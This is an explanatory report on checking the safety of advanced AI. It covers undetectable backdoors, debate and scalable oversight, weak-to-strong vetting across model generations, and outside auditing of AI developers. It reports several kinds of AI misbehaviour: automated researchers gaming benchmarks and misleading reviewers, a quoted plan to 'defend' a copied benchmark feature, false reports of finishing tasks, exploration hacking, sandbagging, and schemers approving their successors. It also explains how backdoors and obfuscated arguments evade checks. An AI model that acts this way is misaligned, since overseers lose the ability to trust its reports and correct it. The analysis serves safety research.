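The other theoretical limit concerns backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a malicious trainer can add one to any model using a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures. The trigger is a valid signature hidden in the input. Testers who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, so no feasible amount of testing will reveal it.

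A stronger result holds for certain simple training methods. A trainer who uses the prescribed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers, can plant a backdoor that even an inspector with the weights and training data cannot detect. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient verifier for these methods can approve clean models and reject backdoored ones, because such a verifier would detect the backdoor. The result does not show that ordinary training produces such backdoors, and a developer can prevent this particular attack by controlling and recording the source of the random numbers.

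*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this threat is narrower when an attacker can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, the attacker could easily install a simple secret rule and the defender could easily reconstruct it, but both failed when the rule was cryptographically hard. This defence requires examples of the trigger, which a developer who merely suspects a backdoor may not have.

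This distinction matters for two of the pathways in Anthropic's risk reports. An agent that could only mislabel data for a later model would face Kaneko's limit. An agent that writes the training code might escape that limit by also controlling the random numbers or the weights. This is a good reason to protect the training code and the source of its random numbers more than the data.

Developments in 2026 give reason to question whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold. Signatures require functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, and nobody has proved that such functions exist. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by Lance Fortnow, describes how an AI system refuted a related conjecture in October by finding an unexpectedly fast method for a standard logic problem. That method is not known to run in polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient attack, so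 it does not overturn the assumption behind signatures, though particular schemes might need longer keys. The stronger result about random numbers rests on separate assumptions, which the refutation doesn't settle either. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had also found cryptographic weaknesses and restricted access to the details. Until they publish those details, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any scheme an attacker might use. A developer should plan as though undetectable backdoors are possible, since a broken signature scheme would help inspectors only if the attacker had chosen it.

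## Judging a system more capable than its judges

Tests and safety cases depend on evaluators who can tell good work from bad. An agent more capable than its evaluators undermines their judgment in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The most obvious difficulty is telling whether an output is sound. If an agent writes a 40-page analysis concluding that its successor is safe, reviewers may understand every sentence and still not notice that one of the experiments could not have supported the conclusion. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests AI models on this task by asking them to compare an experiment's original design with a version containing one planted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two designs influenced their answers. They also favoured specific detail and conventional practice, even when the flaw lay in those features. Real reviewers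 have a harder task because they have no unflawed version for comparison.

An evaluator may also fail to think of the test that would reveal a danger. When Anthropic's staff read the records, they could see that Mythos 5 had done harm, but they had not devised a test that showed beforehand how reckless it could be. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a more capable agent has more ways to misbehave, so evaluators have more to test for.

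Finally, an evaluator may not notice that training has shaped the evidence to win approval. Suppose human raters catch 90 per cent of arithmetic errors in an agent's reports but only 10 per cent of misleading comparisons. Training on their ratings will remove most of the arithmetic errors but leave most of the misleading comparisons, so later reports will look better than they are. This can happen even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone. Some models do reason explicitly about their graders, though, and OpenAI's system card for Astra has a section on this behaviour.

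A more expert reviewer would help with the 40-page analysis, but less with a test that nobody has thought of. An agent trained on her ratings would also gradually learn what she misses.

### When checking is easier than producing

A weak evaluator can sometimes check the work of a much stronger solver. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the solver must decide whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a long list of short conditions. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but anyone can check a proposed solution in minutes. If no solution exists, however, there may be no short proof of that. The claim that an agent will never cause a catastrophe resembles this harder case, because it means that no input leads to disaster.

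Mathematicians can accept even a claim of that kind if it comes with a machine-checked proof. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that in October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the result came with a proof checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

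This worked because the hypothesis can be stated exactly. To state the claim "this agent is safe" in Lean, somebody would have to define the agent, the situations it might meet and what counts as harm. The agent's weights and software define it precisely, but nobody has an adequate definition of the other two.

Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear standards of success "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted, without supporting evidence, that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether. Experiments eventually showed that they were wrong, but a developer who wrongly believes that a powerful agent is safe may find out only by deploying it.

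### Helping a weaker judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. The simplest method is critique, in which one model looks for faults in another's answer and a judge reads both the answer and the critique.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems with known answers. The critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, there was no critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers.

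In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution. Those judges also checked the work less once they had a critic, and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable to the first critique. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before relying on a critic, whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies its claims. The advice is practical, but it rests on only five pairings, and a developer can run the first check only on problems with known answers.

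Task decomposition breaks a question into parts that people can judge. For the 40-page analysis, one part might be whether the code computed the reported figure, and another whether the tests resembled real use. The first question has a definite answer, but the second still requires judgement. Somebody also has to combine the answers, which is hard when several depend on the same assumption.

Researchers also train strong models on labels from weaker ones, hoping that the strong model will learn the task without copying its supervisor's mistakes. They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

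(student − weak supervisor) / (model trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe AI agents that invented and tested methods for training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. The agents recovered 0.97 of the gap between the supervisor's score and that of a strong model trained on true labels. If those scores were 60 and 80 per cent, for example, the model trained on the supervisor's labels would score 79.4 per cent. The work took the agents a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. But calculating the recovered share requires true labels, which a developer judging superhuman work would not have. The developer would have to trust that a method which works on a chat dataset with known answers also works where nobody knows the answers.

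### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software, which runs as follows if the debaters are called Alice and Bob:

1. Alice submits a large change to a program and claims that it works.
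2. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
3. Alice traces the function step by step to defend it.
4. Bob picks one step, a call to a software library, and says that the library doesn't behave as Alice claims.
5. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version.
6. A person looks up the version and decides who is right.

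The judge has checked one fact instead of reading the whole change. The method relies on Bob having a strong incentive to find the weakest point, so that Alice does best by submitting work with no weak points. In theory, if both debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly, a judge with modest resources could settle some questions whose full proofs are exponentially long.

Real debaters have limited computing power, which allows a dishonest strategy called the obfuscated argument. For example, Alice breaks a false claim into 100 difficult subclaims. Bob knows that at least one must be wrong but can't work out which. If he has to name the flaw to win, he can only guess, and if only one subclaim is wrong, he will be right 1 time in 100. Obfuscated arguments turned up in early experiments on debate without anyone designing them.

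One repair is to have Alice write out a full argument that a human could judge. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but for a large program Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, which would undo most of the saving.

In prover-estimator debate, the repair that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Bob now gives each subclaim a probability, and Alice wins only by showing that a particular figure is too high or too low. In the example, Bob could give each of the 100 subclaims a 99 per cent chance of being true. If they are independent and the conclusion needs them all, its chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the judge does not accept it. Alice can't locate the flaw either, so she can't show which of Bob's figures is wrong.

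An honest argument that needs 100 delicate steps can fail for the same reason. The guarantee that an honest Alice wins therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of their subclaims change slightly. A conclusion that needs only 60 of 100 independent tests to come out right would easily hold under Bob's 99 per cent figures. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it could make debate useless for many research questions. An earlier version of the main theorem also defined stability incorrectly and had to be corrected.

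### A safety case based on debate

In May 2025 Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show to rely on this method. Their imagined agent is slightly superhuman and does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, sends back the equivalent of a research paper and is then reset. The danger they examine most closely is sabotage, such as faked results. The safety case has four main claims:

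1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps training it on debates about its work.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about training has the largest gap. A model might avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them, which is called exploration hacking. The developer needs evidence that this hasn't happened, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get it. They also provide no evidence that exploration hacking is the main way training can fail. Their evidence that training can find good play comes from much simpler games.

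The claim about correct answers depends on stability, for which Buhl and colleagues again offer no evidence, and on human judges whose mistakes are mostly random. Random mistakes average out over many debates, but if judges are consistently wrong about something, training will teach the agent to exploit that error. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. A debater might also define a term differently in two branches of an argument, and a judge who saw only one branch would miss the inconsistency.

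Continued training supports the claim about the error rate only if the company can tolerate some mistakes before the agent learns from them. The final claim has to establish how many. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and an error rate of 1 per cent, so it averages 10 bad actions. If sabotage takes 50, a run with random errors will almost never contain enough. But over 100 runs the same rate allows 1,000 bad actions, and an agent that concentrated them in one run would have more than enough. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent the agent from coordinating across runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one model might still coordinate without communicating, because they would reason alike.

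They conclude that "the argument in this sketch is not strong with current techniques". They also doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems could be confined to settings where a few errors are harmless. The sketch is still valuable because it shows clearly what evidence is missing. It also partly answers the complaint from York that AI safety cases only examine finished models, since its central argument is about how the developer trains the agent.

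### How much oversight helps in experiments

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*ₒ)/400))

where *E*ₒ is the overseer's score at the game and *E*ₕ is its opponent's. Equal scores give an even chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11. A model's score at a particular game can differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues measured how one changes with the other. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model was 400 points ahead in general ability, allowing the overseers to work up to it in steps where that helped.

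| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates in all four games generally fall further as the gap widens.

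Some results are more hopeful. In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the overseers but gave the overseen models little benefit. In Backdoor Code, stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, but they didn't hide them any better. The experiments used early 2025 models instructed to misbehave, and the escapes were role-play, so the percentages are poor estimates of the risk at a real company. But they suggest that oversight needs a task on which the overseer has the advantage.

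Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant read either one debate, in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, or one consultation, in which a single AI adviser argued for an answer that might be false. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With consultation, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

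Debate helped these judges, but they began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while judges who heard a single adviser began slightly above it. An accuracy of 57.6 per cent on questions with two possible answers is also far too low to support a safety decision. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that result was not statistically significant.

Weaker AI judges improved less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of copies of one model, the only judge to start with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only judge to start with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse happened in panels of different models. A developer who wants several AI judges should therefore use different models.

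Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### Whether AI can recognise good safety research

AI advisers on safety have to be at least as good as human experts if developers are to defer to them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this for one important skill, choosing between proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

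The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77 per cent from the scores of other researchers, often a different researcher for each proposal in a pair. Where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent, but there were only 50 such pairs.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance. It did better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each proposal addressed it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used little computation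 and couldn't search the web.

Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Sarah Wang (November 2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The sample was small, so the rerun is weak evidence that Astra's judgement is worse than Fable 5's. Together, the results are better evidence that models can improve in general without coming to agree with experts about which research is worth doing. The experts could also be wrong, and the benchmark can't reward a model for having better judgement than theirs.

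### AI systems as safety researchers

AI systems do much better when a benchmark measures their success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and making up facts, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and sharing their results. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

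The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers made proposals. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The paper's later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that people already know how to measure.

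The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer of its proposal. One agent planned to copy a feature of a benchmark and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the attempts became a reported result. However, the monitors that approved the code and looked for cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the 39 cases leave out any cheating that model tends to overlook in its own work.

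A judge can share a blind spot with the model it examines. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, models trained to interpret another network's internal activity. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle was poor at detecting its own fixation in other models but detected the other oracle's. An auditor built from the model under audit could therefore miss that model's flaws.

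Shared flaws also make a large body of evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each report a test that an honest model always passes and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the chance of scheming to about 0.02 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten tests rely on a mistaken assumption that would let a schemer pass every one, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 2.5 per cent. That is about 100 times higher, even though every paper reported its result accurately. Bowkis and colleagues think current debate and decomposition methods have no satisfactory way to combine evidence that is related in this way, and a safety case for a powerful agent would include a great deal of it.

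### Trusting each generation to vet the next

Many plans for superhuman AI start with a model that people can check. That model helps to assess a slightly stronger one, which helps to assess the next. Chen and colleagues tried an early version of one step. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. This is impressive for a weaker model working with about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet could track its progress with an automated audit and didn't have to decide whether the audit measured the right thing.

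Small steps help only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight when both sides are equally capable. Suppose an overseer has an 800-point Elo advantage over an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's score. Against an opponent 1,000 points ahead in general ability, the overseer wins 24 per cent of the time in a single step. If the gap is split into five steps of 200 points, the chance of winning is 97 per cent at each step and 86 per cent across all five. Without the initial advantage, splitting the gap would lower the overall chance of winning from 0.3 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

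Even good vetting lets errors accumulate. Suppose 20 per cent of candidate models are misaligned, vetting catches 95 per cent of those, and every sound model passes. Out of 100 candidates, 80 sound models and 1 misaligned one will pass. If the developer replaces each rejected model with a new candidate, each generation it accepts has a 1 in 81 chance of being misaligned. Over ten generations,

1 − (80/81)¹⁰ ≈ 12 per cent

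If vetting catches only 75 per cent, 5 of the 85 models that pass are misaligned, and the risk over ten generations is 45 per cent. The catch rate might also fall as models improve. If it starts at 95 per cent and drops by 5 percentage points each generation, reaching 50 per cent at the tenth, the total risk is about 48 per cent.

Engels and colleagues express this kind of risk as a half-life, the number of generations after which there is an even chance that oversight has failed. If *p* is the chance of failure per generation, the half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *p*). It is 56 generations when *p* is 1 in 81 and about 11 when *p* is 5 in 85. Two of Anthropic's recent releases were seven weeks apart. At that pace, 11 generations would take about a year and a half.

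These calculations count only the first mistake, after which the plan relies on a misaligned model to vet its successor. If that model is scheming, it may approve others like itself. If it has an ordinary fault, people or an independent model might still catch the problem later, so the figures are too pessimistic for errors that somebody can find and reverse.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt the plan even if the agents aren't scheming. Agents can produce research faster than people can review it, and their mistakes may look unfamiliar to reviewers. The agents can also leave problems unreported. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of samples. Such false reports are fairly easy to expose, but it is much harder to expose an overconfident estimate of a successor's safety before anyone uses the successor.

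### Whether to build what nobody can judge

Some researchers think developers can solve the problem one step at a time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposes using AI systems for a huge amount of experimental safety work, including work on improving oversight, before relying on them for research that is harder to evaluate. The results of Chen and colleagues support the early part of this plan, but TASTE gives reason to doubt that today's models could take over the later part, which requires deciding which research matters and what it shows.

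Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers the present situation roughly fine because companies have learned to observe surprising failures and work on them (*Import AI 461*, 2026). But he thinks developers definitely need better alignment techniques before they can be confident about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly large parts of their successors.

A stricter view is that nobody should build a system too capable for people to evaluate. This follows fairly directly from the burden of proof that Bengio and Russell proposed to the Senate, since a developer hasn't met that burden if nobody can assess its safety case. The usual objection is that such a limit would also rule out valuable systems, including ones that could help with safety. A limit on ability in general would be too broad. The system that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis did something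 no person had managed, and people could still check the result. It would be more sensible to restrict the use of agents for work whose results nobody can check and whose errors nobody can undo.

Others want limits that depend on the evaluators' abilities, as in OpenAI's November proposal to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. The experiments support the idea that the size of the gap between agent and judges matters. To apply such a limit, a regulator would need to measure how well judges, with the tools they would have in practice, detect errors planted in the kind of work the agent does. Those tools would include AI assistants, and the rule would allow a larger gap if the assistants were better. If the assistants shared blind spots with the agent that the people planting the errors didn't know about, the test would overstate the judges' ability, and the regulator would permit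 a more capable agent than they could assess.

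## Having outsiders check the case

An assessor who reads only the finished safety case can find weak reasoning, but can't tell whether the evidence is true or what the developer left out. To learn, for example, that all 60 staged attempts on the coding agent's access controls used the same staff account, an assessor would have to see the logs or talk to the people who ran the tests.

### What an assessor needs

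To check what a model can do, an assessor needs a version without the usual safeguards, because a model can refuse tasks it is able to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside testers of hacking and biological risks received models both with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the models' raw chains of thought to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

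Training records matter most for trustworthiness arguments. A good score on an alignment test means little if the developer trained the model on similar tests, and an assessor can't rule that out without seeing the training data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. This testing also reveals little about the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

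Staff can tell outside assessors what the records omit. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, Anthropic's first answer about training pressure on the model's written reasoning did not hold up once METR asked for details. An assessor who couldn't ask questions would have had to accept that answer.

A model can look less capable than it is if assessors have too little time for elicitation. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had this concern about OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. More computing power can shorten the test runs, but not the time people need to read the results. With 100 copies of an agent running at once, an assessor could finish 300 ten-hour tasks in 30 hours, but one person spending an hour on each transcript would need nearly eight working weeks to read them all. AI tools can speed up the reading, but they may miss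 the same things the agent does.

An assessor without the right to publish can inform only the developer. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing and classed anything produced with an unreleased model as confidential. If OpenAI had held back a model because an assessor found it dangerous, the assessor would have needed OpenAI's permission to report the finding.

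Anthropic also had a veto over Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its August report. It didn't use the veto, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. But even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because readers can't know how many other reviews a company has blocked. Announcing each review before it starts would help, since readers would notice if the review was never published.

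### The arrangements of late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

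OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The table compares these arrangements with those of Britain's AISI.

| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | Main restrictions |
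|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices, with six staff on employee-like terms | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight in training, testing or internal use, with six staff for four months | Redactions, and OpenAI's confirmation for some information from employees |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Initially covers only that run |
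| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work, for six weeks from early December | Redactions, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A training run, using tools that read the model's internal activity | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| AISI | Leading models before release | Developers can refuse access |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches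 Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That is a serious weakness, because an employee with a worry to report may not want the company to know. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

The subjects are well chosen, though. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers two questions that bear directly on whether an agent will go rogue: whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge.

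The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models has the same flaw as the 2025 contracts. If OpenAI decided a model was too dangerous to release, Transluce could not tell the public what it had found, though it would still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

AISI doesn't depend on the companies for money, but it has no legal power to demand their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this arrangement proved in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, so a 17-day interruption could easily outlast the time available for testing before a release.

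### Who pays and who chooses

Companies normally choose and pay their financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid upsetting them. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2002 Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required independent directors to choose the auditor. It also barred a firm from auditing a company if someone in a senior financial post there had been one of the firm's key staff on the company's audit within the past year. To inspect the auditors, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

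Independence rules are not enough unless assessors also get evidence directly. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years, and for some of that time had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without getting confirmation from the bank that supposedly held the money. Someone assessing an AI agent makes the same mistake by accepting transcripts the developer selected when they could have drawn their own sample from the logs.

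Auditors can report more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the results don't show how much each one contributed.

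The main AI assessors have tried to avoid depending on fees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic, though it used Anthropic's models for free. METR also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors and says payment never depends on the result. Transluce declined payment for the pilot and accepted only computing power, equipment and office space.

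Donations can create a weaker version of the same problem. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce doesn't let donors control its findings, and it excludes staff from evaluating a developer in which they have a significant financial interest. Even so, a nonprofit that gets more than a third of its revenue from employees of two developers could lose important funding if it alienates them.

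The developer's freedom to choose its assessor can matter as much as the money. Suppose 1 model in 10 has a serious flaw, and an assessor finds such a flaw 70 per cent of the time and never reports one that isn't there. A favourable report then lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to 3.2 per cent. But suppose the developer quietly hires three assessors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only a favourable report. A flawed model will get at least one favourable report 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, of the time, so the chance of a flaw is 6.8 per cent when a favourable report is published, and readers can't tell from the report that the developer hired more than one assessor.

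OpenAI selected its four assessors and must also approve the individual Transluce staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, and he thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well help OpenAI find faults, but its conclusions deserve less weight as an independent check.

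Personal ties are harder to regulate than contracts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

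His conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check goes too far. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning more than once. In its May review of the evidence on automated research, for example, it objected that a staff survey was too small to reveal much about the risk. But none of these criticisms forced Anthropic to delay a product, so they don't show how either side would behave if a report threatened a major release.

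People also move between developers and assessors, and a tester who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, and for standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Long waits would keep assessors from hiring, for a time, many of the people who understand how leading models are trained, because those people learned it by working for the developers.

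### When they disagree

METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether models in use in July had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published its view, but this didn't require anyone to act. A financial auditor who objects can refuse to approve the accounts, which may alarm lenders and bring in a regulator. An AI assessor's objection has no such automatic effect unless a law or contract provides one.

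At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Under a separate procedure, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

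Redactions have already caused difficulty in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report under the new arrangement. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

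METR was free to disclose the redactions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than silent editing. But METR explained that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

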